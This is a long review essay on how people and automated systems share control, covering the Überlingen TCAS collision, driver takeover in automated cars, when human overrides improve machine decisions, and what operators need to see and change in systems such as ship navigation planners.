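The crews had learned opposite rules. The Tupolev's flight manual described correctly following controllers' instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing's operator had based its training on American guidance that put the TCAS advisory first. The TCAS manufacturer had added to the confusion by describing the system as a backup to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller took priority.

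International guidance was inconsistent too. Since 1997, ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, had instructed pilots in its training objectives to follow TCAS in a conflict, according to its letter of August 2002. However, its operating procedures let pilots use their best judgement. The BFU accepted in principle that pilots should have the last word, but objected to that freedom, arguing that they have no better basis for the decision than TCAS does. Bainbridge had argued much the same about process operators who have to approve a computer's decisions.

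A near-collision in Japan had shown the same danger in January 2001. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. TCAS then advised the 747's crew to climb, but they kept descending, while the other aircraft descended on its own TCAS advisory. The crews saw each other and swerved in time, but the manoeuvre seriously injured nine people on the 747. Japan did not send ICAO its recommendations, which stressed that crews should always comply with an advisory, until a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

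ICAO changed its procedures in 2003. Under the wording it circulated, pilots must follow a resolution advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may refuse only if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground take precedence. The British version, the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, has the same order of priority. Once a pilot reports an advisory, controllers must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the earlier clearance.

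The collision by itself doesn't show that crews should follow TCAS over the controller, because the aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had ignored TCAS and the Boeing had stayed level. The better reasons for following TCAS are that it coordinates both aircraft, works independently of ground equipment and intervenes only after the controller's separation has broken down. Even so, the rule works only if pilots obey it. In both the collision and the Japanese near miss, a crew flew against its TCAS advisory, and a 2008 version of TCAS later allowed more reversals.

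Überlingen is strong evidence for deciding in advance whose instruction counts. It is weaker evidence against haptic shared control, in which each partner can at least sense the other's resistance, because the controller and TCAS were giving separate instructions and neither received any signal from the other. People also still have a part in the task under the new rule, since TCAS chooses the direction and the pilot flies the manoeuvre.

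### Protection that acts without waiting

Some protective systems leave even the action to the machine. A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement such as pressure passes a set limit, without waiting for an operator to agree. Emergency braking in a car works similarly. It may start only when a crash is 0.8 seconds away, which leaves too little time to ask the driver.

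De Winter regards emergency braking as a clear success for traded control and accuses Abbink of excluding it from the debate to protect a general claim. He expects that as automation improves, each new success will be dismissed as not really a case of traded control. His complaint has some merit, but Abbink's exclusion isn't arbitrary. No driver could reliably brake in the last 0.8 seconds, so the task falls outside Abbink's definition of shared control. Both agree that the machine should act by itself there, but they disagree about how much the example proves about ordinary driving.

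Petermeijer gives a better account of why automatic braking works. Sensors can establish fairly easily that a crash is about to happen, and the best response is nearly always to brake hard. Braking also adds little risk, because not braking guarantees a bad outcome. Emergency steering is less suited to automation because the system has to select a side and establish that the space there is free. If it is wrong, the car may avoid one road user and hit another.

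### When the machine hands the task back

Emergency braking finishes before the driver has to do anything. Most traded control in cars requires the driver to take the task back, and the main objection to it is that drivers do this badly.

In 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a person in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated this crash and several fatal ones involving Tesla cars. According to de Winter and colleagues, the board named drivers' distraction and over-reliance as key causes. In one of the Tesla crashes, the car hit the side of a truck after the driver had ignored several alerts to hold the wheel. Noy and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the automation in the Tesla and Uber accidents misread situations that a human driver would be very unlikely to misread. The people in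 the driver's seats probably had the skill to avoid the crashes but weren't using it at the time.

De Winter replies that these crashes also had other causes, including a truck driver who failed to give way and a roadside crash cushion in poor condition. His argument that engineers learn from such crashes is reasonable as a claim about long-term progress, but that learning doesn't protect the first driver to encounter a fault.

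By 2019, Zhang and colleagues had counted 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from a system that lets them look away from the road. Early studies found that drivers often make mistakes when they have little time to take over. They make far fewer when the warning comes early, and researchers usually discuss giving them 10 to 30 seconds of warning.

Mercedes-Benz designed its first system of this kind to give the driver 10 seconds' notice and limited it to 60 km/h on certain motorway sections. A car at that speed covers about 167 metres in 10 seconds. At 120 km/h it would cover 333 metres, so the system would have to detect that far ahead that the driver needed to take over, and it can't give notice of a failure it hasn't detected.

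Better automation can make the remaining handovers worse. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack hypothesis, because taller trees fall harder. In a 2018 experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues, drivers who had used perfectly reliable automation came closer to a collision when they had to take over than drivers whose automation had worked only half the time. They braked later, perhaps because they expected the car to deal with the problem.

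A handover therefore has a cost, which a designer can include in the decision to make one. Banik and Hovakimyan (2025), in *Flip Co-op*, do this in a mathematical model where only one partner controls the vehicle at a time. If the two have the same goal, the person should hand control to the machine only when

V(machine) + h + a ≤ V(person)

V is the expected future cost with that partner in control, including errors in following the route, and h and a are the costs of the change for the person and the machine. Suppose the future cost is 10 with the person driving and 7 with the machine driving, and h and a are both 2. Handing over would bring the total to 7 + 2 + 2 = 11, which is more than 10, so the person should keep driving even though the machine is better at it.

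In the model, a person's attempt to take over can also fail when the machine hasn't offered control. But the model still makes handovers look easier than they are, because control changes within a single time step and both partners have full information about the costs. A driver who looks up from a screen knows little about the situation and needs several seconds to understand it.

### Cars that never ask for a driver

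One answer is to build cars that never hand the task back. A car with no steering wheel can't surprise an inattentive driver with a request to take over. It has to bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches its limits, even if remote staff can help it afterwards. De Winter sees this as the natural endpoint of traded control. He also thinks there is a moral duty to develop such cars, because about 1.35 million people die on the world's roads each year and most crashes involve human error.

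Petermeijer points out a flaw in the argument from human error. The law makes drivers responsible for controlling their cars, so as long as a car works as designed, a person will be blamed for a crash. The statistic on human error doesn't show that a machine would have avoided the same crashes without causing others.

A fair test has to compare crash rates for human and automated driving on the same kinds of road and at the same level of severity. Raw counts can mislead in either direction. US carmakers reported almost 400 crashes involving automated driving technology between July 2021 and May 2022, which Abbink cites as evidence of danger. That count isn't enough to tell whether the technology made driving safer without knowing how far the cars drove and how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Even a lower crash rate might not satisfy the public, since survey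 research from 2019 found that people would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were considerably safer than human drivers.

Abbink is also sceptical of the word "driverless". When the Covid-19 pandemic kept test drivers at home in 2020, the main developers had to suspend operations, which suggests how much their cars still relied on people to catch errors. This criticism doesn't apply to a car that carries passengers with nobody at the controls. Abbink's condition for traded control in such a car is that the company accepts responsibility while the automation is driving.

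### Low complexity and medium complexity

Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter end the Delft debate by agreeing that the choice depends on how complex the environment is. Petermeijer noticed that the other two were imagining different roads. De Winter assumed that automation could already cope with most conditions or soon would be able to, and Abbink assumed that it would struggle with moderately complex ones for years.

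In a simple environment, such as a motorway with clear lanes, the system can predict its limits and warn the driver early enough to take over. Traded control therefore works well there, especially if the car can stop safely by itself when the driver doesn't respond. In a moderately complex environment, the limits are harder to predict and the driver may have only a moment to act, so shared control is better because the driver is already steering. In the most complex environments, such as a city centre full of mixed traffic, the driver will probably have to switch off shared control too and drive by hand.

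They present this as a hypothesis and say that the boundaries will move as the technology improves. The hypothesis fits the evidence reasonably well. Emergency braking responds to a simple situation with a simple action, and TCAS reduces a possible collision to a choice between climbing and descending. In the experiment by George and colleagues, the automation missed a motorcyclist, which is closer to the medium case, and drivers reacted sooner when they were sharing the steering.

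The rule is harder to apply to a new system, because complexity depends partly on the machine. Under the rule, a simple environment and a very capable machine are equivalent, so a street that is complex for one car may be simple for another with better sensors. A designer has to test the automation before knowing whether its environment counts as simple or complex.

Conditions can also change during a journey. If a quiet motorway turns into roadworks within a few hundred metres, a driver who follows the rule would have to switch from traded to shared control or to driving by hand. That switch has all the problems of any handover at short notice. The rule is easiest to follow where the designer can fix the boundary in advance, as Mercedes-Benz did with its approved motorway sections and its limit of 60 km/h.

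## When a person and a machine together do better than either

A person and a machine can compromise on a steering angle, but many decisions leave no room for compromise. If a program marks a fracture on an X-ray and the doctor sees none, the report has to follow one of them. In most such systems the person makes the final decision, so the pair's accuracy can differ from the machine's only when the person overrides it, replacing its decision with their own.

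### What an override is worth

Suppose there are only two possible answers, such as fracture or no fracture. The machine is wrong in a share e of cases. The operator catches a share c of its errors, but also wrongly overrides a share f of its correct decisions. Compared with the machine alone, accuracy changes by

change = e × c − (1 − e) × f

If a machine is wrong in 10% of cases, it makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. An operator who catches half of those errors corrects 50 decisions. If the operator also wrongly overrides 5% of the machine's 900 correct decisions, that adds 45 new errors. The net gain is 5 correct decisions, or 0.5 percentage points.

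If the same operator works with a machine that is wrong in only 1% of cases, 1,000 decisions will include 10 errors and 990 correct decisions. The operator corrects 5 of the errors and spoils about 50 of the correct decisions, so accuracy falls by about 4.5 points. This happens even though the operator is no worse than before, because a more accurate machine makes fewer errors that the operator can correct and more correct decisions that the operator can spoil.

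The operator breaks even when c ÷ f equals (1 − e) ÷ e. To break even with a machine that errs 10% of the time, the operator must catch errors at 9 times the rate at which they override correct decisions. If the machine errs 1% of the time, they must catch errors at 99 times that rate. The operator in the example catches them at 10 times the rate, so they improve accuracy only if the machine errs more than about 9% of the time.

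This calculation treats every mistake as equally serious, which few hospitals or airlines would do. With the 1% machine, the operator prevents 5 machine errors but makes 49.5 wrong overrides. Overriding therefore reduces total harm only if a missed machine error does more than about 9.9 times as much harm as a wrong override. That may well be true when the machine has missed a cancer and a wrong override means an unnecessary scan. But a wrong override can also be the more harmful mistake, as when a doctor dismisses a cancer that the machine had marked.

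The formula assumes two options, so overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one. With more options, an operator can spot an error and replace it with another, so c should count only successful corrections. The examples also keep c and f fixed as the machine improves, though they would probably change. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates judges who respond less to an algorithm when it is less accurate. In those simulations, a trial with a poor algorithm understates how much algorithmic advice can change judges' decisions.

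### Beating both members

Researchers speak of synergy, or complementarity, only when a person and a machine together do better than either would alone. A pair that beats the machine can still do worse than the person. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show that synergy depends on how the pair settles disagreements. They first assume that when the person and the machine agree, the final decision is their shared answer. The pair then beats the machine if the person is right more often than wrong in the disagreements where the final decision goes with the person. It beats the person if the machine is right more often than wrong in the disagreements where the decision goes with the machine.

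Neither condition requires either partner to be especially accurate, but something about the particular case has to indicate which one is right. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that the pair generally cannot do better than both partners under a rule that uses only each partner's overall accuracy.

Shared mistakes limit how much a person and a machine can gain by working together, because choosing between two wrong answers doesn't help. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 4% of cases, so picking the right answer every time they disagree would give 96% accuracy. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, both are wrong in about 17% of cases, and the highest possible accuracy is about 83%.

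In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim that above a certain correlation between the partners, no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat the better partner. Their simple formula for that threshold holds for partners who do little better than chance, but they illustrate it with partners who are right 75% or 80% of the time. The general finding that higher correlation makes it harder for a team to beat its better member is therefore more believable than the exact threshold.

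### The 2024 meta-analysis

The most cited study of whether real pairs meet these conditions is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They searched three databases for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 and followed the citations of the papers they accepted. A paper qualified only if it gave results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together, with enough detail to calculate the size of the difference. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

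The results from such different tasks were combined using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By this measure, the pairs did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever member was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

| Comparisons included | Pair against its better member (g) |
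|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| Human better alone | +0.46 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks rests on only 34 comparisons and could be zero, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. Results differ much more by whether the person or the AI was better alone. One study in the collection tested both cases with the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. When sorting pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone.

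Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This is plausible, but there is also a simpler explanation. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Someone who is already better than the machine needs only a little good advice from it to do better than either would alone, while someone who is much worse has to accept nearly all of its advice just to match it.

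### Criticisms and newer evidence

People in these experiments had little chance to find out when the machine was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined all 74 papers. The typical study had a single session of 30 trials with no practice, and never told participants whether their answers were correct. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, the person and machine together averaged +0.12 relative to the better of the two alone, compared with −0.17 without feedback.

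Both of those estimates are compatible with zero, and no study had varied feedback alone, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Even so, the criticism is good, because a radiologist who has used a program for a year and seen the biopsy results is in a very different position from someone on their thirtieth hotel review.

Another objection is that the AI was out of date. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about supervising AI systems, points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022 and 2023. The newest evidence doesn't support reading this as the start of an improvement.

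Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with generative AI, using an almost entirely new set of 420 peer-reviewed papers. Pairs again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. Leaving out experiments with unusual results reduced that shortfall to 0.20. Pairs did better against the same benchmark when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work.

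AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction for this analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. An auditing agent built on another developer's model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of those made after reading the full paper. A more basic weakness is that only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a result for the AI alone, so most of the research on working with generative AI can't show whether a person and the AI together did better than the AI alone.

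Collaboration can still succeed in some cases even if it falls short on average. In a stock-ordering experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who could revise a language model's orders scored 0.534 on average, about 10% higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of the two alternatives without that collaboration.

### What happens with professionals

Doctors might do better than people paid by the task. Campagner and colleagues collected seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the machine's answer and then made a final decision. The counts of right and wrong answers at each step are enough to calculate every term in the override formula.

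| Task | Machine wrong (e) | Errors caught (c) | Correct decisions overridden (f) | Pair against better member (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 17% | 49% | 16% | −5.6 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 30% | 29% | 17% | −3.6 |
| Knee MRI | 20% | 66% | 20% | −3.0 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 19% | 39% | 10% | −0.5 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 20% | 63% | 10% | +1.6 |
| Colorectal lesions | 27% | 42% | 5% | +3.4 |
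| Spinal X-rays | 22% | 86% | 11% | +9.4 |

The clinicians' final decisions were better than their unaided ones in all seven studies, but better than the machine's in only three. In those three, the clinicians were already more accurate than the machine without its help. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024.

In the four studies where the pair failed, clinicians kept a wrong answer against a correct machine roughly 6 to 11 times as often as they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Campagner and colleagues call these failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts suggest nearly the reverse. The radiologists reading knee scans caught two-thirds of the machine's errors, a better rate than in the colorectal study, where the pair succeeded. The knee-scan pair failed because the radiologists also rejected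 a fifth of the machine's correct decisions.

Asking clinicians to commit to an answer first may have made them more stubborn. Five of the seven studies also used a simulated AI, so the researchers could choose its errors. But a larger study, described in the conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, found the same stubbornness. Pranav Rajpurkar's team tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays. The AI alone outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure of accuracy, yet the radiologists did not improve on average when they saw its output, because they gave it too little weight.

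Other medical results are more encouraging, mostly because they use the easier comparison, with unaided clinicians. In the randomised trial *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. The gain is useful, but it isn't evidence of synergy, which requires doing better than the AI alone as well. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and only 36 of them also reported how the AI did alone.

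*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 healthcare studies, in which people and AI together outperformed either alone less often than expected. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies of language models. In those that also tested the AI alone, clinicians working with it did not always outperform it.

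Evidence from courts also suggests that averages across operators can mislead. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites evidence that American judges often override recommendations to release defendants, typically for the worse. It also cites a child-welfare service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm, possibly because they picked out the relevant parts of the extra information they had. In a group like that, letting everyone or no one override the algorithm gives worse results than letting only the better judges do so.

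### From thirty trials to one emergency

The machines in the seven clinical studies were wrong in 17% to 30% of cases. A collision-avoidance system or a reactor's protection system would be useless at that rate. If a machine errs once in 1,000 decisions, most people in a 30-trial experiment would never see it fail. For an operator to break even, the share of the machine's errors they caught would have to be 999 times the share of its correct decisions they wrongly overrode.

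Operators' habits would change as well. People who rarely see an error will probably override less often, which lowers f. They may also stop noticing errors, as Bainbridge feared, which lowers c. Suppose the machine is wrong 1% of the time and wrong overrides have fallen to 0.3%. An operator who still catches half of the errors raises accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while one who catches a tenth of them lowers it by 0.2. Researchers can learn very little from a short laboratory task about how many errors an operator will catch after two uneventful years.

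An emergency may also be unlike anything in the machine's training data, but adding a person doesn't always help in such cases. *Confirmation bias* notes that in 2021 a different group led by Liu tested people and AI on unfamiliar kinds of examples in three tasks, and the pair did no better than the AI alone. Still, human judgement must sometimes be most valuable in these situations, as people often assume.

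Even when a machine's overall error rate is too low for an operator to improve on it, the operator may be useful in some cases. Suppose a machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, and 6 of them fall among 20 cases with a faulty sensor. The operator from the first example, who catches half of the errors and overrides 5% of correct decisions, would cause a net loss of about 45 correct decisions if free to intervene in every case. If the operator could override only in those 20 cases, they would correct 3 errors and spoil 0.7 of a decision on average, for a gain of 2.3. Rajpurkar proposes a similar division for radiology, in which the AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians handle the rest. This only works if something reliably marks the doubtful cases, so it does not help with silent failures, which by definition give no warning.

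A deployer could find out whether the combination does better in its own operation by running a substantial trial. The trial would have to compare the machine alone, trained operators alone, and the two together under the override rule the deployer means to use. The operators should be the people who do the job, with their normal equipment and workload, and they should use the system for months before the final measurements. A hospital can test the machine alone without putting patients at risk by running the program on the same cases, with its output hidden from the doctors, while they treat patients as usual. Researchers would later compare every decision with the best available evidence of the right answer.

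The trial should report c and f separately, for each kind of case and, if there is enough data, for each operator. The deployer should also decide, before seeing the results, how serious each kind of mistake is relative to the other. Otherwise it can choose a ratio afterwards that justifies whatever it already does.

Rare errors make c hard to estimate. When c is near 50%, researchers need about 96 machine errors to estimate it to within 10 percentage points either way. At an error rate of 1%, that takes about 9,600 decisions. A revised version of *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes an April 2026 trial in which 101 physicians each worked through six cases, two of them with an assigned AI model. That is a respectable size for measuring average performance, but if the model were wrong 1% of the time, the 202 assisted cases would contain about two errors.

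The only practical way to test how operators respond to the rarest emergencies is to plant faults in a simulator. The faults have to be infrequent and unannounced, unlike those in the Delft motorcycle experiment, where every automated run contained one. Even then, the trial can only measure responses to faults someone thought to plant.

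## What operators need to see and change

An operator can correct a machine's mistake only if they notice it and can change the outcome. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) therefore say that where mistakes are dangerous, people working with an automated system must be able to see what it is doing and what it will do next, and to redirect it smoothly when they see a reason to. In their view, many systems without these qualities work adequately only because resourceful operators compensate.

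### What to show

A common starting point for deciding what to show is the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2014 and extended it in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018). They borrowed its structure from Endsley's 1995 account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, understands it and projects what will happen next. The model has a level of information to support each step:

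- Level 1 is what the system is doing, including its current state, goals and plans.
- Level 2 is why it is doing it, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain those predictions are.

Each step in Endsley's account builds on the one before, but the SAT levels are independent. A satellite navigator, for example, can show an arrival time (level 3) without showing the reason for the route (level 2). Uncertainty belongs to level 3, but some experiments added it to the display separately, so it is easier to treat it as a fourth question, how uncertain the system's output is.

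One research system based on the model simulated a robotic mule that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Its display used icons to show the mule's plan and the main consideration behind it, such as time or resources. It also showed the projected arrival time and resource use, with halos around map symbols to mark uncertain information. The soldiers could also see what the mule's software inferred they were doing, so they could notice mistakes.

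### Seeing without being able to steer

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) sets out three requirements for people and robots that depend on each other's work. Observability means each can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what the other knows about the task and surroundings. Predictability means each behaves regularly enough for the other to plan around it. Directability means each can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning. For an operator, directability is how far they can change what the system does without switching it off.

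The SAT levels cover observability and predictability, but the original model had no equivalent of directability. Similarly, soldiers could see which consideration was driving the robotic mule's plan but couldn't change its priorities, though Chen and colleagues intended to add controls for reordering them. In their 2018 version of the model, information flows both ways and the person can directly influence the system's decisions. They also describe planning software for groups of unmanned vehicles that lets an operator revise the constraints on a plan and ask for the reasons behind it.

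Johnson and colleagues cite a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, in which scientists worked with a robot in a desert. The scientists couldn't watch the robot carry out their commands and didn't always understand why it had made a decision. They also had no authority over some actions, which only the robot could perform. A better display might have solved the first two problems, but it wouldn't have given the scientists authority over those actions.

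Operators may also be able to intervene without seeing what the automated system is doing. The air traffic controller at Überlingen could tell the Tupolev's crew to descend, but couldn't see that TCAS was issuing an instruction to climb.

Automation creates a need for directability. Johnson and colleagues point out that a blind person who relies on a guide dog to find a safe path has a new need, which is to control where the dog leads them. Similarly, when a company installs an automated navigator on a ship, officers who used to steer by hand need a way to direct it. If the only control is an off switch, an officer who disagrees with one of the navigator's assumptions has to take back the whole task, often at short notice.

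### A course change at sea

Suppose a ship is heading north at 15 knots at night. Another ship, 4 nautical miles to the east and 4.3 to the north, is heading west at the same speed. If neither changes course or speed, they will come within 0.2 miles of each other in about 17 minutes. The northbound ship has to keep clear because the other is on its right. A planning system on the bridge proposes turning 30 degrees to the right, which would take the ship behind the other at a distance of 1.7 miles.

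| Question | What the officer sees | What it takes to show this |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system doing? | The proposed turn, every vessel the system is tracking, and its goals: pass at least 1 mile away and arrive by 06:00 | The system's outputs |
| Why? | The ships would otherwise pass 0.2 miles apart. Slowing to 10 knots would leave 1.4 miles but make the ship late | Outputs, if the system records why it ruled out each option |
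| What does it expect? | Closest approach of 1.7 miles, in 13 minutes | Outputs |
| How sure is it? | Give or take 0.3 miles if the other ship holds its course and speed. The radar often misses small wooden boats | Outputs, known limits and test results |

The officer can see the lights of two fishing boats to the northeast, where the turn would take the ship. Neither boat is among the vessels that the system is tracking. The officer also knows that the port has postponed the ship's berth until 08:00, so there is no longer any reason to arrive by 06:00. A system with good directability would let the officer change any of the following:

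- The goal: ask for a wider gap between the ships.
- A constraint: drop the 06:00 arrival, or mark the water around the fishing boats as closed.
- The chosen option: slow down instead of turning.
- The timing: wait a few minutes to see what the other ship does.

The officer drops the arrival time and closes off the fishing boats' area. The system then proposes slowing to 10 knots. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which an operator with separate intelligence tells a planning system to ignore one of its three constraints. Without level 2 information, the operator might not realise that an unimportant constraint was affecting the plan.

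Under the new plan, the gap will shrink to 0.2 miles again if the other ship also slows to 10 knots, whereas the original turn would still have left 1.1 miles. An officer who knows this will watch the other ship's speed. Without updated predictions, directability gives officers more ways to override a good decision with a bad one. The system should therefore recalculate its level 3 predictions after every change the officer makes, and preferably before the officer commits to it.

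The officer can also wait only so long. Even if the ship could slow and turn instantly, slowing to 10 knots would no longer leave a mile of clearance after about 5 minutes, and a 30-degree turn would no longer do so after about 8. The display should show these deadlines, and the officer needs to know what will happen if they pass. In a 2001 design by Fong that Johnson and colleagues build on, a robot could ask a person whether it was able to drive through something, and decided for itself if no answer came in time. That may suit a slow robot on open ground, but on a ship the officer and the company should agree before the voyage what the system will do if the officer doesn't answer.

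Some ships' pilots have already used a display that addresses part of the fourth question. Linköping University's *Explain yourself* describes the display, which predicts a vessel's movement and shows how different GPS filter settings change the prediction. If changing the settings barely moves the predicted path, the pilot can worry less about having chosen the wrong ones.

### What takes the code or the training data

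For the items in the table, the officer needs the system's outputs, an honest account of its limits and the results of relevant tests, but not its source code or training data. To allow the four kinds of change, the developer must build the right controls but need not reveal how the software calculates a route.

Access to the system's internals matters more for checking what the officer sees. A planner that follows written rules can record which rule excluded an option. If the planner uses a trained neural network, the stated reason may come from a separate program that only approximates how the network reached its decision. A tester without access to the network can still run a useful check by removing the 06:00 arrival time and seeing whether the proposal changes. Checking more fully whether the stated reason produced the decision would require access to the network.

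Similarly, the officer needs to know that the system often misses fishing boats. Investigators who want to know why, and what else it is likely to miss, may need to find out how many such boats were in the training data, since test results alone won't reveal to the officer a weakness that nobody tested for.

This division weakens the claim that a developer must choose between keeping its code secret and giving operators enough information to steer. But a developer may also want to keep its test results and known faults secret, and the officer needs those. Whether the law requires developers to give them to the shipping company is a separate question.

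### The case for automation that nobody sees

If automation is reliable, there is a good case for showing operators much less. Companies install it partly to free people's attention, and every item on a display uses some of that attention. Suppose a ship's autopilot makes 200 small rudder corrections an hour and reports each one. An officer who takes 3 seconds to read each report spends 10 minutes of every hour on information they can't use, instead of looking out of the window for hazards such as fishing boats.

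Showing operators more decisions, such as every borderline one, may also tempt them to interfere. If the machine is very reliable, wrong overrides can easily outnumber useful ones. On this view, designers should focus on reliability and let operators forget the system is there, much as the pilot of an unstable aircraft doesn't follow each correction the computer makes.

This argument works when the operator has nothing to add and any failure will be obvious. The officer has nothing to add to individual rudder corrections, but a failure may not be obvious. Suppose a fault in the steering gear slowly starts to pull the ship to the left. The autopilot applies more and more right rudder, and the heading looks normal until the rudder can turn no further. This is the hidden, growing fault that Bainbridge warned about. The officer could notice it much earlier by glancing at one figure, such as the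 average rudder angle needed to hold the course.

The course change is a different kind of decision because it is rare and the officer has time to consider it and knows about the fishing boats and the berth. A high success rate in testing wouldn't make that knowledge redundant unless the tests included situations like this one. Johnson and colleagues accept that too much information can be as bad as too little, and say designers should provide enough to support the work that people and machines do together. That is sensible, but designers still have to find out how much is enough for each task.

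### Before and after the watch

Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, accepts much of the case for showing operators less. He argues that automation can't save operators mental work if they have to know everything it is doing and why. He proposes that they treat it more like a subordinate, agreeing on the aim and acceptable methods before the task and reviewing the result afterwards. He has since argued that operators should receive information at these quieter times if they can't absorb it during the work.

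On the ship, the officer could go through the plan with the system before the watch begins. Suppose the plan is to head north until 02:00, then turn northwest and slow down for a narrow strait. At 01:45 the officer knows, without reading a display, what the system is doing, why it hasn't turned yet and what it will do in 15 minutes. The system mainly has to report departures from the plan. After the watch, the officer could review the options the system rejected and learn to predict its choices better.

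*The more you know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019), a study of automated driving, gives this some support. It found that people's trust fell temporarily after the car malfunctioned or they had to take over, and that clear information before the drive could prevent the fall. This shows that people can use what they learn beforehand to make sense of a later fault, but not that they handle the fault any better, which matters more on a bridge. Barber and colleagues have written guidelines for how to divide information between the periods before, during and after a task, with defence against small drones as their example.

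A plan describes only what should be happening. If a fault takes the ship off its planned route and also stops the system from reporting this, the officer will wrongly believe the ship is on course. A review after the watch comes too late for that voyage. The display therefore still has to show the system's current state, even if most of the reasoning can wait until the review.

Designers can also reduce the detail when an operator is busy. In *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, Scali and Macredie (2019) imagine a person driving to a series of points, directed by a software navigator that learns of new points during the trip and plans the order of visits. When there are only a few points, the navigator gives the position of each and the order in which to visit them. When new points arrive too quickly for the driver to follow, it gives the exact position of the next point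 and roughly where the others are concentrated.

An officer in a crowded strait could have a similar display, with details of the nearest threat and a rough picture of the other traffic. Scali and Macredie present the idea as a hypothesis. They note that the simpler picture loses information, and that people would need practice with both versions so that the switch didn't confuse them. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that letting operators choose the level of detail made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did.

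### Advice that matches the controller's own methods

A system may also need to explain less if its advice is what the operator would have done anyway. An air traffic controller can separate two aircraft on crossing courses in several safe ways, such as turning one behind the other or changing the altitude of one, and controllers prefer different ones. In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) use the term "strategic conformance" for the match between the machine's approach and the controller's own.

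One study used simulations with 16 professional controllers and traffic of varying complexity to test how controllers respond to suggestions that match their own approach. Some suggestions were replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, although the controllers believed that software had produced them. Others used a different approach. Controllers accepted the matching suggestions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster.

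Yet the controllers rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions (23.8%), according to TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance*. They may not solve the same problem the same way every time, or they may dislike advice from any source, including a colleague. Westin, Borst and Hilburn designed a follow-up with 14 controllers to examine the consistency of their solutions, bias against software as the source, and the way the display presented the advice. If inconsistency is the main cause, controllers' shifting preferences limit how well any system can match them.

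A smaller study, *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016), tested nine trainee controllers with two kinds of display. The trainees accepted advice more often when it matched their own methods, by about as much as in earlier studies, but the effect wasn't statistically significant. With so few participants, this is weak evidence either way. Trainees may also have less settled methods for the software to match.

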